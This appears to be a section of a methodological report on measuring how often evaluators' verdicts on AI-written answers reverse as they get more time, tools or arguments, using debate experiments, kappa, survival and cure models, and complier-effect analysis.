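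### Arguments on both sides

A factorial design can separate the effect of arguments from that of spending longer on a question. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 16 judges chose between a right and a wrong answer to questions about short stories. They had up to five minutes for each judgment, could look at the story, and saw short quotations from it. In one condition, they also read an argument for each answer before their first judgment and a rebuttal of each argument before their second. In the other, they judged twice without arguments. The extra time and second look therefore could not explain any difference between the two conditions' second judgments.

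Parrish and colleagues also used two payment schemes. One made it worthwhile to abstain unless a judge was at least 60% sure, and the other raised this to 75%. The table gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions:

| Arguments | Confidence needed | First judgment | Second judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 74.8 / 17.1 / 8.0 | 74.8 / 17.5 / 7.7 |
| None | 75% | 63.3 / 13.7 / 23.0 | 66.7 / 13.7 / 19.6 |
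| Both sides | 60% | 72.8 / 20.4 / 6.8 | 72.2 / 20.7 / 7.1 |
| Both sides | 75% | 60.6 / 13.3 / 26.1 | 64.7 / 13.3 / 22.0 |

Neither the arguments nor the rebuttals had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, though with so few judges a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. The table shows only net change, not how many judges changed their minds.

Payment had a much larger effect than arguments, roughly tripling the share of abstentions. If abstaining counts as a verdict category, a change in payment partway through a study would produce reversals unrelated to effort. The comparison between the payment schemes is also weaker than the one between arguments and no arguments, because judges had more practice by the time they worked under the stricter scheme. Parrish and colleagues introduced that scheme after judges had proved more confident than expected.

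The judges saw the arguments for both options together. When arguments arrive one at a time, their order can affect the verdict, so researchers should reverse it for half of the evaluators. They also have to decide when to ask for a verdict. Suppose 20% of people switch to "yes" after each argument in favor and switch back after each argument against. The reversal curve then stays at 20% if researchers record a verdict after every argument, but at zero if they record one only after each pair of opposing arguments. Recording after each pair is usually more informative, provided that the order within pairs varies between evaluators.

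It makes more sense to balance the two sides by giving their writers the same time, information and incentive than by matching the number or persuasiveness of their arguments. Even if both sides have the same number of arguments, one side's may be better. Weakening the stronger side until both are equally persuasive removes the evidence that should change people's minds. Parrish and colleagues paid writers defending the correct option a bonus of 20 cents for each judge who chose it. Writers defending a wrong option, which was harder, earned 75 cents for each judge who chose it or abstained.

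Parrish and colleagues checked whether the writers had made the best case they could by having pairs of raters score arguments from 1 to 10, according to whether the raters could think of a better one. Average scores ranged from 7.1 for rebuttals supporting wrong options to 7.9 for rebuttals supporting correct ones. The method can't detect better arguments that neither the writer nor the raters thought of.

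A method from ecology can be used to estimate how many arguments are still missing. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose two people independently list arguments about an item. One lists 12 and the other 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Since the two lists contain 14 different arguments, about one is missing. The estimate is likely to be too low, because both people will tend to find the obvious arguments and miss the subtle ones.

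The most direct way to test whether verdicts have settled is to commission new arguments and show them to people who have already judged the existing set. If these people reverse their verdicts more often than a control group that spends the same effort without the new arguments, the original set lacked arguments that matter. If they do not, the new arguments may have been weak or repetitive, so researchers should also have raters judge how much the new arguments add.

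### Effort that makes verdicts more repeatable without moving them

Researchers can directly set how much an AI judge reasons and have it grade an answer again with no memory of its earlier grade. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, used two models at three reasoning settings each to grade answers to 24 Taiwanese exam questions. Each of the six combinations graded eight sets of answers three times, for 3,456 grades in total. Raising a model's reasoning effort changed the average grade by at most 0.006 of full marks. But for one model, the standard deviation of repeated grades for the same answer fell from 0.080 of full marks at low effort to 0.038 at high effort.

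In such a case, comparing one low-effort grade with one high-effort grade would often show a change, even though more effort had not moved the typical grade. Only repeated grades at both levels can show that the typical grade stayed the same.

For most questions, Lin's judges could compare each answer with an official one, so they had little to work out for themselves. When Lin removed the official answers and scoring criteria for 12 questions, grades rose and the judges agreed less with one another. Their grades also moved away from those the panel had given with full guidance, and effort now made a difference. For the same model, the average gap was 0.143 of full marks at low effort and 0.114 at high effort. Grading without official answers is closer to the situation in which people rely on a careful human verdict. However, these figures come from a single round of grading, and the study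 had no human graders.

Two other studies of AI judges also found that more effort left some errors in place. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) found that more computation steadily reduced random variation in AI models' judgments, but a consistent bias remained. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter* (2026), reasoning effort affected neither accuracy nor leniency, while more detailed instructions made judges stricter. If people behave similarly, giving evaluators only more time could make their verdicts very repeatable without correcting a misunderstanding they share.

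### Choosing and spacing effort levels

The lowest level should give evaluators enough time to read the item. Otherwise, the first step of the reversal curve mostly shows people finishing their reading. A small pilot can show how much time they need. Bago and colleagues based their seven-second deadline on a reading test, and Parrish and colleagues also used a pilot to set their limit. In the latter pilot, three-quarters of judgments took at most 101 seconds when judges had only the arguments and at most 195 seconds when they could see the story. Parrish and colleagues allowed five minutes, which is close to the sum of these times.

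Levels should usually grow by a constant factor rather than a constant amount, because an extra minute matters more to someone who has had one minute than to someone who has had sixty. In Evans's pilot, the total time tripled at each step for political claims and quadrupled for puzzles. The spacing also affects how settled verdicts appear. On political claims, 12%, 11% and 5% of participants changed sides during successive periods of 40, 120 and 360 seconds, or 18%, 5.5% and 0.8% per minute. With steps of only 40 seconds, the curve would have flattened much earlier, while many changes of mind were still to come.

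The highest effort level tested has to be well above the level behind the verdicts that people want to use as a standard. If a developer relies on twenty-minute verdicts, a schedule that ends at twenty minutes cannot show whether more time would change them. An hour would be a more useful endpoint, as long as evaluators can use the extra time, for example to read more sources or check a calculation.

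Researchers should introduce one kind of effort at a time or vary the kinds separately, and give evaluators enough time to use each new tool or argument. Payment, instructions and verdict categories should stay the same throughout. Researchers should also fix the effort levels before collecting the main data, because if they choose the stopping point after seeing the curve, they can stop where it happens to look flat.

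Not every evaluator has to reach the longest time limit. With cumulative limits of 1, 4, 16 and 64 minutes, 1,000 complete sets of verdicts would take up to 1,067 hours. If all 1,000 evaluators gave a one-minute verdict and a random 100 continued to the end, the total would be up to about 122 hours, but the later steps would have a wider margin of error. Researchers have to choose at random who continues, because if they send on only the people who are still unsure, or only the items on which people disagree, they will probably find more reversals than they would among all the verdicts.

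## How reversals are counted, modeled and projected

After evaluators complete an effort schedule, researchers have to decide whether the verdicts have stopped changing. Organizers of Delphi panels face the same decision, because they need a rule for when to stop sending out questionnaires. Dajani, Sincoff and Talley proposed a chi-squared test for stability, which they wanted established before anyone checked for agreement. The test compares how many panelists gave each answer in one round with how many gave it in the next. A small test statistic suggests that the distribution of answers does not depend on the round.

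Holey, Feeley and colleagues (2007), in *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus*, objected that the chi-squared test checks whether the answers are independent of the round, not whether they are stable. In the fingerprint retest, for example, 91 verdicts changed but the totals stayed almost the same. The chi-squared statistic for those totals is about 0.04, below the 3.84 needed to show a difference at the usual 5% level. The test also treats the two rounds as separate samples, although the same people answered both.

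Other common tests have the same weakness. *Terminating Sequential Delphi Survey Data Collection* (Kalaian and Kasim, 2012) reviews seven statistics for deciding when to end a survey. One is McNemar's test for yes-or-no answers, which divides (b − c)² by b + c, where b and c are the numbers of people who switched in each direction. The fingerprint verdicts give 9/91, or about 0.1, because b and c are nearly equal.

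In one of Kalaian and Kasim's invented examples, 11 experts rate an item in two rounds. Ten experts change their ratings, three of them by three points, and the average rises from 2.73 to 3.55. Because a paired t-test gives a p-value of 0.18, Kalaian and Kasim conclude that there was little change and that the organizers should drop the item from the next round. But the test concerns only the average, and with 11 people it could easily miss a real shift even in the average. They also suggest using a correlation coefficient, but if every expert raised their rating by one point, the correlation would be perfect even though every rating had changed.

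A better statistic links each person's answers across rounds. Cohen's kappa does this and also allows for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of answers that people repeated and p_e is the share they would have repeated by chance. Kappa is 1 if everyone repeats their answer and 0 if they repeat no more often than chance would predict. Holey and colleagues used a weighted version, which treats large changes as more serious than small ones. They had 12 students of nursing, physiotherapy and occupational therapy rank eight statements about teamwork by importance in three rounds. The table gives kappa for four of the statements:

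| Statement | Rounds 1 and 2 | Rounds 2 and 3 | Rounds 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.642 | 0.836 | 0.432 |
| 2 | 0.697 | 0.516 | 0.596 |
| 4 | 0.498 | 0.490 | 0.470 |
| 7 | 0.313 | 0.711 | 0.375 |

For statement 1, agreement was 0.836 between rounds 2 and 3 but 0.432 between rounds 1 and 3, which was lower than for either step. Anyone who compared only the last two rounds would have thought that opinions had settled. Small changes can add up to a large drift, so researchers should compare the first level with the last as well as each level with the next.

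These figures are rough. Two students missed round 2, so comparisons with that round could include only ten people, which may explain part of the difference. The researchers also rephrased some statements between rounds, whereas a study of effort must keep the wording the same.

### Hazard and survival

Kappa describes one pair of levels at a time. To describe a whole effort schedule, researchers can borrow from *survival analysis*, which statisticians developed to study how long people live or how long machines last. The event of interest here is a verdict's first reversal. If T is the level at which this happens, the hazard at level t is

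h(t) = Pr(T = t | T ≥ t),

the probability that a verdict reverses at level t if it has not reversed before. The *survival function* S(t) is the probability that it gets through level t without reversing. It is the product of the chances of surviving each step:

S(t) = (1 − h(2)) × (1 − h(3)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

Suppose 200 people each judge an AI-written answer after 1, 4, 16 and 64 minutes of work. At level 2 (4 minutes), 40 of the 200 verdicts reverse. At level 3 (16 minutes), 16 of the remaining 160 reverse, leaving 144. Four of these evaluators then stop responding. At level 4 (64 minutes), 7 of the remaining 140 reverse.

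| Level | Not yet reversed | Reverse at this level | Hazard | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 160 | 16 | 0.10 | 0.720 |
| 4 | 140 | 7 | 0.05 | 0.684 |

Statisticians call this a *life table*, which *Describing Discrete-Time Event Occurrence Data* presents as the basic tool for summarizing such data. The estimated share of verdicts that get through all three steps without reversing is about 68% (95% interval about 62% to 75%). The share of final verdicts that match the first one may be higher, because some evaluators switch and then switch back.

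Researchers can also estimate how the hazard varies with, say, the difficulty of the item or the evaluator's expertise. They create a row of data for each verdict at each level, up to and including the level at which it reverses or the last one before it is lost. They then fit a logistic regression:

log(h / (1 − h)) = α_t + xβ.

The term α_t gives each level its own baseline, x describes the item and the evaluator, and β measures how strongly those characteristics are associated with reversal. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this model to study when AI agents switch from deferring to making a claim.

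### Projecting beyond the last level

The hazards in the example halve at each step. If they keep halving, the next ones will be 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, and about 65% of verdicts will never reverse. If the hazard instead stays at 5%, nearly all verdicts will reverse eventually.

The data do not show which of these projections is right. With 7 reversals in 140 verdicts, the 95% interval for the last hazard runs from about 2% to 10%, so the hazard may not have fallen since level 3. Even if the hazard keeps falling toward zero, every verdict will eventually reverse unless the hazards at all later levels add up to a finite total. Hazards equal to 20% divided by the step number (20%, 10%, 6.7%, 5% and so on) have no finite total, but after three steps they are hard to tell apart from hazards that halve at each step, which do.

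"Eventually" can also mean an impractical amount of work, because each level in this schedule has four times as many minutes as the one before. If the hazard stayed at 5%, half of the verdicts would still not have reversed after six more levels, when each evaluator would have spent more than 4,000 hours on one answer. Projections for the next level or two are more useful and depend less on the assumed hazard. Two more levels would bring the total to about 17 hours, and survival would then be 66% if the hazard kept halving and 62% if it stayed at 5%.

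Any such projection assumes that later levels will involve much the same kind of effort as earlier ones. Marshall (2018), in *Taking Another Look at Counterarguments*, reports that in past surveys, a third to a half of respondents typically switched their answer after hearing information that might change it. A low hazard after an hour of solitary work is therefore weak evidence of how often verdicts would reverse at a level that added opposing arguments.

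A constant hazard may also be just noise. If 5% of verdicts in the same-effort control also reverse, the last step shows no excess reversal. The prediction that nearly all verdicts will reverse then means only that people who are asked often enough will at some point give a different answer, not that more scrutiny would overturn their verdicts.

Comparing hazards with a control group becomes harder after the first step. By level 4, the group with more effort may have already reversed most of its shaky verdicts while the control group still has many, so the two groups' unreversed verdicts are no longer comparable. *Changing a View Is Not Amending a Record* (2026), which simulates how people correct their public statements, deals with this by calculating the chance of a correction for the same fixed group in every round, including agents who have already made one. Researchers cannot do this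 with people, because once someone has reversed at level 2, nobody can observe when they would otherwise have first reversed. Researchers can instead randomize again before each step, assigning half of the unreversed verdicts to the next level and half to repeat the current one.

### Verdicts that go missing

The life table drops the four lost verdicts after level 3. This is called *censoring*, and it causes no bias if the lost verdicts would have reversed as often as the others. But if unsure evaluators are more likely to quit, which statisticians call *informative censoring*, the remaining verdicts will look too stable.

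Losing only four verdicts adds little uncertainty about survival, which is 68.5% if none of the four would have reversed at level 4 and 66.5% if all of them would have. If researchers had instead lost 40 verdicts and seen 5 of the remaining 104 reverse, the hazard would still be about 5%, but survival could be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

The Delphi study by Holey and colleagues shows how a few missing people can distort the results. Seven of ten participants agreed with statement 3 in round 2, and seven of twelve agreed in round 3. Agreement fell from 70% to 58% because two students who had missed round 2 returned and disagreed. Kalaian and Kasim note that when experts miss a questionnaire, Delphi organizers commonly exclude them from later rounds and delete their earlier answers. Doing so here would have hidden the two students' disagreement.

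People who leave a study can also differ from the rest in how hard they work. *Survey Experience and Nonresponse in an Online Probability Panel* (2025) notes that less engaged and less motivated panelists drop out earlier. If such people would have repeated their verdicts without looking at the item again, losing them makes the estimated hazard too high rather than too low, so researchers can't assume they know the direction of the bias. They can pay evaluators mainly for completing the schedule, ask those who leave how sure they were, and report the best and worst cases alongside the main estimate.

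### Why the hazard falls

The hazard can fall without any particular verdict becoming more secure. Suppose a third of the 200 verdicts have a 60% chance of reversing at every level, and the other two-thirds never reverse. The hazard at level 2 is 20% (60% of one-third). Most of the unstable verdicts have then reversed, so the hazard falls to 10% at level 3 and 4.4% at level 4. These hazards almost exactly match the pattern in the life table.

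Statisticians call unmeasured differences of this kind *frailty*. They may come from the items, since some answers are harder to judge, or from the evaluators, since some people waver more. Separating these sources requires that each evaluator judge several items and that several evaluators judge each item. The regression can then include a term for each evaluator and each item. Its margins of error also have to account for the dependence between verdicts by the same person or on the same item.

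Individual verdicts can also become more secure. An evaluator who has checked every figure in an answer has fewer places left to find an error. She may also have become attached to her verdict or stopped working on the item.

*Evidence of Herding and Stubbornness in Jury Deliberations* (Burghardt, Rand and Girvan, 2017) argues that jurors' opinions harden with time. In its model, jurors tend to adopt the majority's opinion, but become more resistant to change the longer they have held their current one. The model fitted data from civil trials in Oregon and California better than versions without herding or without growing stubbornness. However, the researchers had only the final votes and the length of deliberation, and inferred how opinions changed during deliberation. Opinions could also seem to harden if some jurors are more stubborn from the start, because those who change their minds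 easily will have done so early.

### Verdicts that reverse more than once

An analysis of first reversals treats someone who corrects a mistake and keeps the new verdict the same as someone who goes back and forth. Hill and Kriesi (2001), in *Classification by Opinion-Changing Behavior*, tried to separate these groups. They used a survey that asked Swiss citizens about six policies to reduce pollution from cars, four times over nearly two years. Their model extends Converse's division between people with firm opinions and people who answer more or less at random. It has three groups:

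- *Opinion holders* stay on the same side throughout.
- *Vacillating changers* answer independently each time.
- *Durable changers* switch sides or form an opinion once, and then keep it.

The table gives the estimated percentage of people in each group:

| Policy | Opinion holders | Vacillating changers | Durable changers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limits | 53 | 39 | 8 |
| Tax on carbon dioxide | 40 | 53 | 7 |
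| Large increase in gas price | 44 | 48 | 8 |
| Electric vehicles | 39 | 57 | 4 |
| Car-free zones | 58 | 40 | 2 |
| Parking restrictions | 37 | 58 | 5 |

These are estimates because nobody can observe the groups directly, and a vacillating changer may give the same answer four times by chance. Hill and Kriesi analyzed only people who answered a question all four times, which left out about 37% of the sample. But a separate analysis of the missing data led to much the same conclusions.

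If evaluators of AI outputs behave like these respondents, most first reversals will come from people who go back and forth, not people permanently persuaded by extra effort. Researchers could count a reversal only if the evaluator keeps the new verdict at the next effort level, and apply the same rule to the control group. This would remove much of the vacillation from the count, but researchers could not classify reversals at the last level without adding another level.

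A *multi-state model* uses all the changes. It treats each verdict category as a state and estimates the probability of moving from each state to every other at each step. For example, if 10% of "correct" verdicts become "incorrect" at every step and 30% of "incorrect" verdicts become "correct", the split approaches 75% "correct" and 25% "incorrect" from any starting point. After that, the split stays the same even though 15% of all verdicts reverse at every step, 7.5% in each direction.

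The simplest multi-state models assume that only the current verdict affects the next change. This is doubtful if some evaluators vacillate and others don't, since someone who has switched twice is probably more likely to switch again. Researchers can check the assumption by comparing how often evaluators switch next if they have just changed their verdict with how often they switch if they have held the same one for several levels of effort.

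Some apparent reversals are recording errors. If evaluators press the wrong button 2% of the time, about 8% of verdicts will seem to have reversed at least once over four levels even if nobody changes their mind. A single slip in the middle of the schedule adds two reversals, one away from the intended verdict and one back. Asking evaluators to confirm every verdict would catch many slips. If they had to confirm only changed verdicts, some might go back to their old verdict to save trouble.

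Probabilities near 50% cause a similar problem. Suppose an evaluator is settled at 52%, but her reports are normally distributed around this figure with a standard deviation of five points. Two of her reports will fall on opposite sides of 50% about 45% of the time. Someone settled at 80% with the same variation would almost never report a figure below 50%. For similar reasons, *simulating change* discusses the reliability and resolution of yes-or-no survey questions that measure beliefs.

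If researchers add an "unsure" category between 40% and 60%, a small change in probability can still change the verdict at either cutoff. They can instead count a reversal only when a probability goes from below 40% to above 60%, or the other way. This rule doesn't count a move from 50% to 95%, so they should also report the average size of the changes.

### Cure models and sufficient follow-up

The example with two kinds of verdict, one of which never reverses, is a simple *cure model*. Boag (1949) and Berkson and Gage (1952) introduced these models, which researchers now often use for cancer patients, some of whom never relapse. Applied to verdicts, the survival function is

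S(t) = c + (1 − c) S_u(t),

where c is the share that never reverses and S_u(t) is the survival function for the rest. As effort increases, S_u(t) falls to zero and the curve levels off at c. In the example, c is two-thirds and S_u(t) falls by 60% at each step.

Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, warn that a cure model estimates proportions and is not suited to classifying individuals. They also recommend asking experts whether a cured group is plausible before fitting one. A group that will never change its verdict is plausible when people who have read the manufacturer's leaflet judge a misstated dose. It is less plausible when people judge advice about a family dispute, where someone can always raise a new consideration.

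A good fit does not establish that any verdicts are permanent. Suppose 31% of verdicts have a 60% chance of reversing at each level and the other 69% have a 2% chance. The hazards at the first three levels would be about 20%, 11% and 6%. All of these verdicts would eventually reverse, but researchers with 200 verdicts could not reliably distinguish this case from the one in which two-thirds never do.

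Cure models therefore need *sufficient follow-up*, which means that the study continues past the point at which the last verdict that can reverse would have done so. Maller and Zhou proposed a test of this in the 1990s, based on how long the study went on after the last event. They count the events, N, in a window just before the last event that is as long as the quiet period after it. With n participants, they calculate

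α = (1 − N/n)^n.

A value below 0.05 suggests that the quiet period is too long to be a coincidence and that follow-up was sufficient. In the 200-verdict example, seven verdicts reversed at the last level, so there was no quiet period and no evidence that the schedule was long enough.

Suppose researchers now add a fifth level and none of the remaining 133 verdicts reverse. That result is compatible with a hazard of up to about 2%. But if the researchers treat the level numbers as times, α is (1 − 7/200)^200, or about 0.0008, which looks like very strong evidence. The test is a poor fit for effort schedules because they have a few large steps, whereas patients have a continuous record. Even in its own field, Maller and Zhou noticed that the test can wrongly declare follow-up sufficient more often than it should, and *Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes*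 (2023) reports simulations in which a 1996 version had the same fault, especially with longer follow-up.

Later tests differ in which mistake they guard against. Maller and Zhou start by assuming that follow-up is insufficient and look for evidence against it, while Xie and colleagues start from the opposite assumption. Yuen and Musta (2024), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction*, consider it safer to assume insufficient follow-up when in doubt, because wrongly declaring it sufficient leads to false conclusions about the share cured. They also relax the requirement, treating follow-up as "practically" sufficient if only a small share, such as 1%, of the people who can have the event would have it after the study ends. This suits verdicts better, since nobody can name an amount of effort after which a verdict can no longer change.

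Their test assumes that events do not become more frequent toward the end. A schedule that introduces a search engine or opposing arguments at a late level could easily break this assumption. Easy and difficult items may also need different amounts of follow-up. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates* (Yuen, Musta and Van Keilegom, 2025) extends the test to such groups, because requiring every group to pass a separate test makes it too hard to show that follow-up was sufficient.

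Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe a simpler check used by Selukar and Othus, who divide the estimated survival of people who can have the event by the survival of everyone, both at the end of the study, and recommend a ratio below 0.05. Under the model in which two-thirds of verdicts never reverse, 6.4% of the verdicts that can reverse have not done so after level 4, compared with 68.8% of all verdicts. The ratio is 0.093, so follow-up is too short by this standard. One more level would lower the ratio to 0.038. However, the calculation relies on the fitted model, and the data also fit a model in which every verdict eventually reverses.

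Cancer research shows that a flat curve can mislead even with far more data. Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026) analyzed deaths from prostate cancer among 30,743 patients followed for up to 6.9 years in *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time*. The survival curve ended at 82.6%, but they estimated from their model that 76.9% of patients would never die of the disease. They also estimated that the study would need another 1.9 years for the curve to come within 5 percentage points of its final level, and another 13.3 years to come within half a point.

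Such estimates are very unreliable when samples are small. In simulations by Silva-Resende and colleagues with 100 people, three-quarters of them cured, and short follow-up, the estimated time needed averaged 6.2 with a standard deviation of 19.8, while the true figure was about 2.1. Researchers also cannot correct for short follow-up by assuming that it always shifts estimates in the same direction. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cite a study of six cancer trials, each analyzed at two follow-up times, in which early estimates of average survival sometimes differed considerably and unpredictably from later ones.

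No study appears to have applied hazard or cure models to human verdicts across increasing levels of effort. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) uses survival analysis to study when AI models start to contradict themselves under pressure in a conversation. The closest studies of people are surveys that repeat the same questions over time. In *The Dynamics of Party Support for New Labour, 1991-2008*, Stegmueller, Neundorf and Scotto concluded that only a third of their English sample ever considered moving to or from the Labour Party. Their work and that of Hill and Kriesi show that researchers can use repeated answers to estimate the share of people whose views are stable. But neither survey gave people more time, tools or arguments from one wave to the next, so they cannot show how quickly the hazard of reversal falls as effort rises.

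## Whether evaluators used the extra time and tools

Researchers can give evaluators twenty minutes and a search engine, but they can't easily make them use either. One evaluator might answer after ninety seconds, another might leave the page open while she cooks dinner, and a third might read for the full twenty minutes without searching for anything. A reversal curve includes all three verdicts at the higher effort level.

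If few evaluators use the extra time and tools, verdicts can look settled even when more research would change some of them. This may have happened in Evans's pilot. For example, if extra research raises an evaluator's chance of reversing by 20 percentage points but only 5% of evaluators do any, excess reversal across all evaluators is one percentage point, which few studies could distinguish from zero.

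### Ways to check take-up

A *manipulation check* is a test of whether participants received or understood what an experiment was meant to give them. For extra time and tools, researchers have several options:

| Check | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Active time | Minutes in which the page is visible and the evaluator scrolls, clicks or types | Reading without touching the computer; idle scrolling |
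| Search and page logs | Queries, pages opened and time on each | Searches on a phone; whether the evaluator understood the page |
| Keystrokes | Typing, deleting and pasting | Reading and thinking |
| Notes | Facts and reasons the evaluator wrote down | Unwritten reasoning; reasons made up after the verdict |
| Questions about the new material | Whether the evaluator took in a particular fact | Whether that fact influenced the verdict |

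A question about the new material shows whether evaluators read it only if they can't answer from the item or from general knowledge. Suppose 70% of evaluators correctly answer a four-option question about a manufacturer's leaflet. If everyone who read the leaflet knows the answer and everyone else guesses, about 60% read it, because (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.60. But if 35% of a control group that never saw the leaflet answer correctly, the estimate falls to (0.70 − 0.35)/0.65, or about 54%.

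Checks can also change how evaluators work. People who know that researchers are logging their searches may run a few for show. Writing notes makes people spell out their reasons, which itself takes effort, so evaluators in the same-effort control have to write them too. A question about the leaflet's maximum dose shows evaluators which fact matters. Asking it after the verdict keeps it from influencing that verdict, but it can still influence the one at the next effort level.

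The political scientist Blackwell and his colleagues describe a similar problem in survey research. Questions asked before a treatment can change how people respond to it, and some studies have found that such effects last for weeks. Questions asked after the treatment avoid this, but the treatment may influence the answers. To measure the effect of a check, researchers could give it to a random half of the evaluators at each effort level and compare their reversal rate with the other half's.

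### Why excluding people breaks the randomization

When a check shows that many people ignored the extra time, dropping them and analyzing the rest can give badly misleading results, as a large replication of an experiment on cooperation shows. Rand, Greene and Nowak reported in 2012 that people are more generous when they decide quickly. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated one of the 2012 experiments in 21 laboratories with 3,596 participants, mostly students, and fixed the main analysis in advance.

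Each participant joined a group of four and received $4 or a similar amount in local currency. They chose how much to put into a common pot, which the researchers doubled and split evenly among the four. Each dollar contributed returned only 50 cents to the person who gave it, so people who cared only about their own earnings would give nothing. The researchers randomly assigned participants to decide in less than ten seconds or to wait at least ten seconds.

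In the time-pressure group, 65.9% of participants took too long. In the delay group, only 7.5% answered too soon. The table shows how many percentage points more of their money people contributed under time pressure than after a delay:

| People included | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8.6 | −0.37 |
| Only those who obeyed the time rule | 15.31 | 10.37 |

The replication found essentially no effect when everyone was included (95% interval −2.60 to 1.86). The apparent ten-point effect came from excluding people. Earlier studies had found that people who decide quickly tend to contribute more, whatever their instructions. Excluding slow people from the time-pressure group therefore leaves a quicker and probably more generous group, while the delay group keeps nearly all its slow people.

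In the Copenhagen laboratory, participants under time pressure contributed 53.5% of their money on average, and those who had to wait contributed 61%. When the researchers kept only people who had obeyed the time rule, the time-pressure group shrank from 107 to 42 and its average rose to 73.3%. The delay group lost only nine people and its average fell only slightly, to 60%. Time pressure now seemed to make people more generous instead of less.

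In *Reflections on the Time-Pressure Cooperation Registered Replication Report*, Rand (2017) replied that the replication could not rule out a real effect. When he adjusted for traits that the laboratories had measured, such as trust and experience with similar games, the difference among those who obeyed the rule stayed at about 12 points. He accepted that unmeasured traits could still explain the difference.

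Bouwmeester and colleagues pointed out that if time pressure raised contributions by ten points among those who obeyed, it must have lowered them among those who did not, since the overall difference was close to zero. Rand thought this possible because of an on-screen countdown, which he had suggested to improve compliance. Participants could still answer after it reached zero, but some may have thought that their choice no longer counted, or become confused or annoyed. Nobody could check whether participants had changed their choice after the countdown ended, because for many of them the software had recorded only the time at which they submitted their final answer.

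The same problem arises in experiments without time pressure. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, warn against excluding people, or adjusting the results, based on anything the treatment could have affected. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, show that the common practice of excluding people who fail such a check can cause serious bias. They instead calculate the range of effects that the data allow among people who would pass the check whichever group they were in.

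For example, suppose 100 evaluators get extra sources and 100 do not, and everyone then answers an attention question. With the extra sources, 72 evaluators pass, of whom 18 (25%) reversed their verdicts. Without the extra sources, 90 pass, of whom 9 (10%) reversed. The difference among those who passed is 15 percentage points.

But suppose that anyone who passes after reading the extra sources would also have passed without them. Then about 18 of the 90 who passed in the control group would have failed with the sources, and should not be in the comparison. The reversal rate among the remaining 72 is zero if those 18 include all 9 reversals, and 12.5% if they include none. So the effect could be anywhere from 12.5 to 25 percentage points, even before allowing for sampling error.

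### The assignment effect and the complier effect

The safest comparison keeps all evaluators in their assigned groups, whether or not they used the extra time or tools. This is *analysis by assignment*, which medical researchers call intention-to-treat analysis. Suppose researchers offer 1,000 evaluators twenty minutes for a second judgment and give another 1,000 one minute again. In the first group, 40% use the extra time and 18% of all verdicts reverse. In the second group, 10% reverse. The difference of 8 percentage points is the *assignment effect*, and also the excess reversal.

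This is the figure a developer needs to predict what will happen if raters like these are offered twenty minutes. Someone who wants to know whether verdicts survive twenty minutes of actual work needs the effect on people who use the time when it is offered and would not otherwise have it. They are called *compliers*, and the average effect on them is the *complier effect*. Imbens and Angrist (1994) called it the local average treatment effect. It equals the assignment effect divided by the difference in take-up:

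complier effect = (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.40 − 0) = 0.20, or 20 percentage points.

Suppose that 144 of the 180 reversals in the group with more time came from the 400 people who used it, and 36 came from the 600 who did not. Because assignment was random, the one-minute group should also contain about 400 people who would have used the extra time and 600 who would not. The offer made no difference to people who ignored it, so the 600 in the one-minute group should also have produced about 36 reversals. The other 400 would then account for about 64 of that group's 100 reversals.

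| Group | Would use extra time (400) | Would ignore it (600) | Everyone (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered twenty minutes | 144 (36%) | 36 (6%) | 180 (18%) |
| One minute again | 64 (16%) | 36 (6%) | 100 (10%) |

The extra time raised the reversal rate among the 400 by 20 points, from 16% to 36%. Two simpler comparisons would exaggerate the effect. The reversal rate among people who used the extra time was 30 points higher than among those who ignored it, and 26 points higher than in the whole one-minute group. In this example, people who would use the extra time were more likely to reverse even without it, perhaps because they were less sure of their first verdict.

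Low take-up also makes the estimate less precise. With 400 evaluators in each group instead of 1,000, the 95% interval for the assignment effect would run from about 3 to 13 points, and the interval for the complier effect from about 8 to 32. A study with 40% take-up would need roughly six times as many evaluators (1/0.4²) to estimate the complier effect as precisely as a study in which everyone used the extra time.

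### When the calculation fails

The calculation treats random assignment as an *instrumental variable*, meaning something that changes whether people receive a treatment but affects the outcome in no other way. Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1993) set out this approach in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*. *Framework for Instrumental Variables* gives the formula under the assumptions of independence, exclusion and monotonicity. The assignment must also change take-up, or the formula divides by zero.

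*Independence* means that the groups differ only by chance, apart from their assignment. Randomization ensures this at the start, but the groups can become different if people drop out. For example, if evaluators who dislike long tasks leave when offered twenty minutes, those who stay may be more patient than the one-minute group.

*Exclusion* means that the offer affects verdicts only through use of the extra time. It fails if people offered twenty more minutes suspect a trick in the answer and change their verdicts without doing any more work. It also fails if the researchers set the threshold for "use" too high. Suppose they count only people who spent at least ten extra minutes, but another 20% of the group spent five extra minutes and some of them reversed as a result. Dividing 8 points by 40% would then attribute all the added reversals to people who spent ten minutes or more. With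 a five-minute threshold, take-up would be 60% and the average effect about 13 points.

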